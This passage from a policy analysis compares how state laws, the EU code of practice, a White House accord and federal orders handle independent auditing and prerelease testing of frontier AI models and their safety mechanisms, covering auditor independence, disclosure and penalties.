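| White House accord | Six companies | Controls, monitoring and detection | No timing given | An outside auditor or evaluator | Nothing required | Report to a board committee |

According to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), the laws of California and New York, like parts of the EU's AI Act, generally require developers to assess their own risks and disclose the results, while Illinois also requires an outside check.

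In rules that resemble licensing, New York and Illinois also forbid a large developer to deploy a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file. The information the two laws list for this statement is about the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, not about safety.

### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, including by attacking them, and to reduce serious risks. It lets developers do the testing themselves. The code of practice, published in July 2025, is stricter. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the Act, and those that don't sign must show compliance in other ways. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

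Under that chapter, a signatory must finish a full risk assessment before it puts a model on the European market, and qualified outside evaluators must do some of the testing. A signatory doesn't need outside evaluators if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it searched early, for instance with an open call lasting twenty business days, and found nobody qualified. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

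Under the first exception, the company itself compares the new model with its older one, and it could conclude that the new version is no more dangerous even when the retrained classifier around it has new blind spots. The second exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but it means a shortage never has to delay a launch.

The code's duties continue after launch. Signatories have to give some outside evaluators free access to their models, again except for models that are similarly safe. Signatories may not train on the evaluators' tests without permission, which addresses one of Bucknall and colleagues' concerns. They also may not retaliate against evaluators for publishing their findings, as long as the evaluators follow the company's disclosure policy. A year after the code came out, Barton-Cooper and Gleave were still asking for similar protections for people who report jailbreaks.

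The public sees little of this. Signatories send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model, but they publish a summary only where that helps to assess or reduce the risks, and they can leave out commercial secrets and anything that would weaken their safeguards.

The AI Act has a firmer rule for some biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces. Once that part of the Act applies, an outside body will have to assess the system before sale, unless the maker has followed official technical standards. This is appointed review, and the assessors must keep what they learn confidential.

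### The Illinois audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's AI safety law on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that the law's audit has no counterpart in California or New York.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives auditors access to everything they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of whatever the company has published. The company can require auditors to work on its premises and restrict what they copy or write down. The auditors must report whether the company substantially complied, where it deviated and why, and how good its internal controls are. They must also describe their methods and any conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a redacted copy and a summary.

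None of this has to happen before a launch. A company could release a model in February, withdraw it in October and be audited in December. At launch it has to publish only a transparency report, which must state how far outside evaluators were involved. The company could lawfully report that none were involved, provided that was true and consistent with its framework.

The law could affect safety mechanisms most through the framework, which must describe the company's approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and "the effectiveness of mitigations". The company must then comply with its framework, which makes voluntary promises enforceable. For example, if a developer's framework promises that outsiders will attack every new classifier for thirty days before launch, but the developer launches after ten, the auditor should report it and the attorney general can sue. But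 a developer that promised only to consult outsiders "where appropriate" would not have broken its promise by launching after ten days, so the law also gives companies a reason to promise less.

The penalties are small for companies of this size. The maximum for a first violation is $1 million, which is 0.2% of revenue for a company that barely qualifies and 0.005% for one with $20 billion in revenue. The EU could fine the larger company $600 million.

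Outsiders can't use freedom of information requests to see what the company redacted, because the law exempts the unredacted audit report and the auditors' working papers, even when state officials hold copies. Bernstein used a freedom of information request to learn some of NIST's reasons for choosing among ciphers.

#### Who audits the auditors

In Illinois, the developer chooses and pays its auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must have shown competence, but the state doesn't keep a list of approved firms, so a developer can still look for a lenient auditor.

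CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) summarises a California law that requires the state to set up a public register of AI auditors by January 2029. After that, only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits of compliance with state AI rules. Auditors may not take on a client if a financial or personal tie would impair their judgement, and people can report misconduct to the state. An early draft barred auditors from taking a job with a client for twelve months after an audit (similar to the waiting period Brundage and colleagues suggested), but the final version bars this only during the audit.

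A second Californian law, SB 813, requires the state to publish criteria by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in AI risk. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, said California was acting because Washington was unable or unwilling to. His office calls the framework voluntary, and under the full text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to hire one of these auditors. The incentive to hire one is modest. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, a court can consider that the system passed an audit under the state's standards, but this doesn't settle the case.

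### California and New York

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require identical frameworks and transparency reports. Both laws therefore require developers to describe their use of outside evaluators, but don't require them to use any.

In 2025, the New York legislature passed a version of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* that would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A 2026 amendment repealed that text, and the act now relies on disclosure, incident reports, and penalties for developers that make false statements or break their own frameworks.

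The state has since opened a research centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, to evaluate advanced AI systems, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. The centre will also help the office that enforces the act to review companies' frameworks. Developers don't appoint these reviewers, which is unusual among the arrangements so far, but the reviewers may still depend on developers for access. The duties listed in The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, which covers developments up to late November 2026, don't include giving the centre a model or a safeguard to test before release.

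### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord. Each company committed to four layers of control: monitoring its models in training and use, an internal team to check that the monitoring works, an independent outside auditor or evaluator to check the same thing, and a board committee to receive the reports and see that problems are fixed.

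The third layer is closer to a review of safety mechanisms than anything in the state laws. According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, the outsider assesses whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". An auditor who took that literally would have to attack the classifiers and monitoring systems, as METR's employees did at Anthropic and OpenAI.

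The accord leaves almost everything else to the companies. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement names no common auditor or test method, although the companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The agreement also has no deadline before launch, no duty to publish and no penalty. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary.

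Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, one of the signatories, thought the accord should give people more confidence that the technology will work as intended. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a turn towards light regulation, four months after an order set up government scrutiny of models before release. According to the accord, it may make sense to turn its steps into law later.

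### Publishing a mechanism's design

None of the laws or agreements in the table requires a developer to publish the design of a safety mechanism, let alone its code or weights. The state laws come closest, because they require a company's framework to describe how it applies mitigations. A company could probably meet that requirement by saying that it trains and tests classifiers. It can also redact anything that would endanger its trade secrets, its cybersecurity or public safety, and the details of a classifier could fall under all three.

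In Illinois and New York, a developer that redacts information must describe, as far as it safely can, what kind of information it removed and why. Barrett and colleagues wanted the same for safety cases.

Swiss law requires electronic voting systems to be open to public review. Under a Federal Chancellery ordinance in force since July 2022, a system's source code and documentation must be published free of charge, except for standard components from other suppliers, such as operating systems. Anyone may examine the code, run it and publish the findings, and people who submit useful reports of flaws must receive a reward. A canton needs federal approval before it uses a system in a vote, and approval depends on meeting these conditions, so publication must come before use. General-purpose AI models need no such approval before launch.

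### Federal vetting before release

US policy on government review of AI models has changed several times since 2023. President Biden's order that year required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government, and Trump revoked it on his first day in office in January 2025. On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an order creating what PPC Land calls a voluntary prerelease review framework, which lets developers give the government early access to their newest models. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) describes the National Security Agency's role in the framework as central.

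Anthropic called the order an important step, and OpenAI and Google expressed similar views (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's Chris Lehane said democratic institutions should keep developing safety frameworks, with input from technical experts and other interested groups, to promote accountability and public trust.

Emma Hatheway had criticised the plan a month earlier, when it was known only from a press report, in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (2026). She argues that a review means little if the government won't act on the result, and that companies shouldn't help design the process that reviews them. She has the same doubts about CAISI, the existing government tester, which works through voluntary agreements, concentrates on national security and describes itself as industry's "primary point of contact". She thinks its tests may be rigorous but aren't independent of the industry.

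Ten days after Trump signed the voluntary order, his government used export controls to force Claude Fable 5 off the market, which complicates her first objection. The government can act on what it learns about a model even under a voluntary framework. But it had no published standard for when to act, and a confidential review by an intelligence agency won't supply one. Outsiders would have to trust the agency's judgement, as they did with Skipjack.

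Hatheway would prefer a network of research institutes at universities and non-profits, with their own computing power and stable funding. The institutes would test systems before and after deployment, publish their methods and results, and study subjects that security agencies neglect, such as privacy. She answers the objection that scrutiny slows innovation by arguing that people adopt technology they trust, and cites a survey in which 54% of respondents were wary of AI. She thinks governments and philanthropists could share the cost. New York's centre resembles one such institute, but a network would still need access to developers' systems, and Hatheway notes that developers often refuse it to groups they don't already work with.

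Federal AI policy could change again soon. In October 2026, Trump set up a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials to coordinate it. Their report on AI's risks and opportunities is due within 120 days, or by early February 2027.

### A standards body run by the industry

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led body to test advanced models before deployment. He argued that AI is progressing too quickly for existing methods and that testing must be rigorous but adaptable. By mid-September Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing such a body, according to a CNN report cited in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026).

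Hassabis bases his proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes rules for American stockbrokers and checks whether they follow them. A body like that can hire specialists and revise its tests faster than a legislature can amend a law. But FINRA's authority comes from the government. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join, a federal agency supervises it, and a firm that it expels can't continue the same business. An AI body without government backing would depend on its members' consent, and a company that disliked a result could leave.

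Elon Musk suggested that competitors, including three or four leading Chinese companies, should test one another's models before release. Rivals already do much of the attacking in NIST's competitions, where the designs are public. Under Musk's proposal, an AI company would have to show unreleased products to competitors that could copy them and would gain from delaying them.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would require developers of frontier models to embed outside evaluators, which Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to do voluntarily. The bill has sponsors from both parties and OpenAI's support.

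Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, welcomes the interest in outside testing but warns that testers "can't change companies' behavior" by themselves. She wants agreed measurements, a way to tell the right people outside the company when a model fails, and an obligation to correct the fault. She expects evaluation to become a formality unless responsibilities are clearly divided, and she points to the limits of third-party assessment in finance and aviation. Rubio-Licht concludes that a developer whose model fails should have to fix it or hold it back. Of the measures in the table, only the EU's AI Act lets an authority take a general-purpose model off the market because of its risks.
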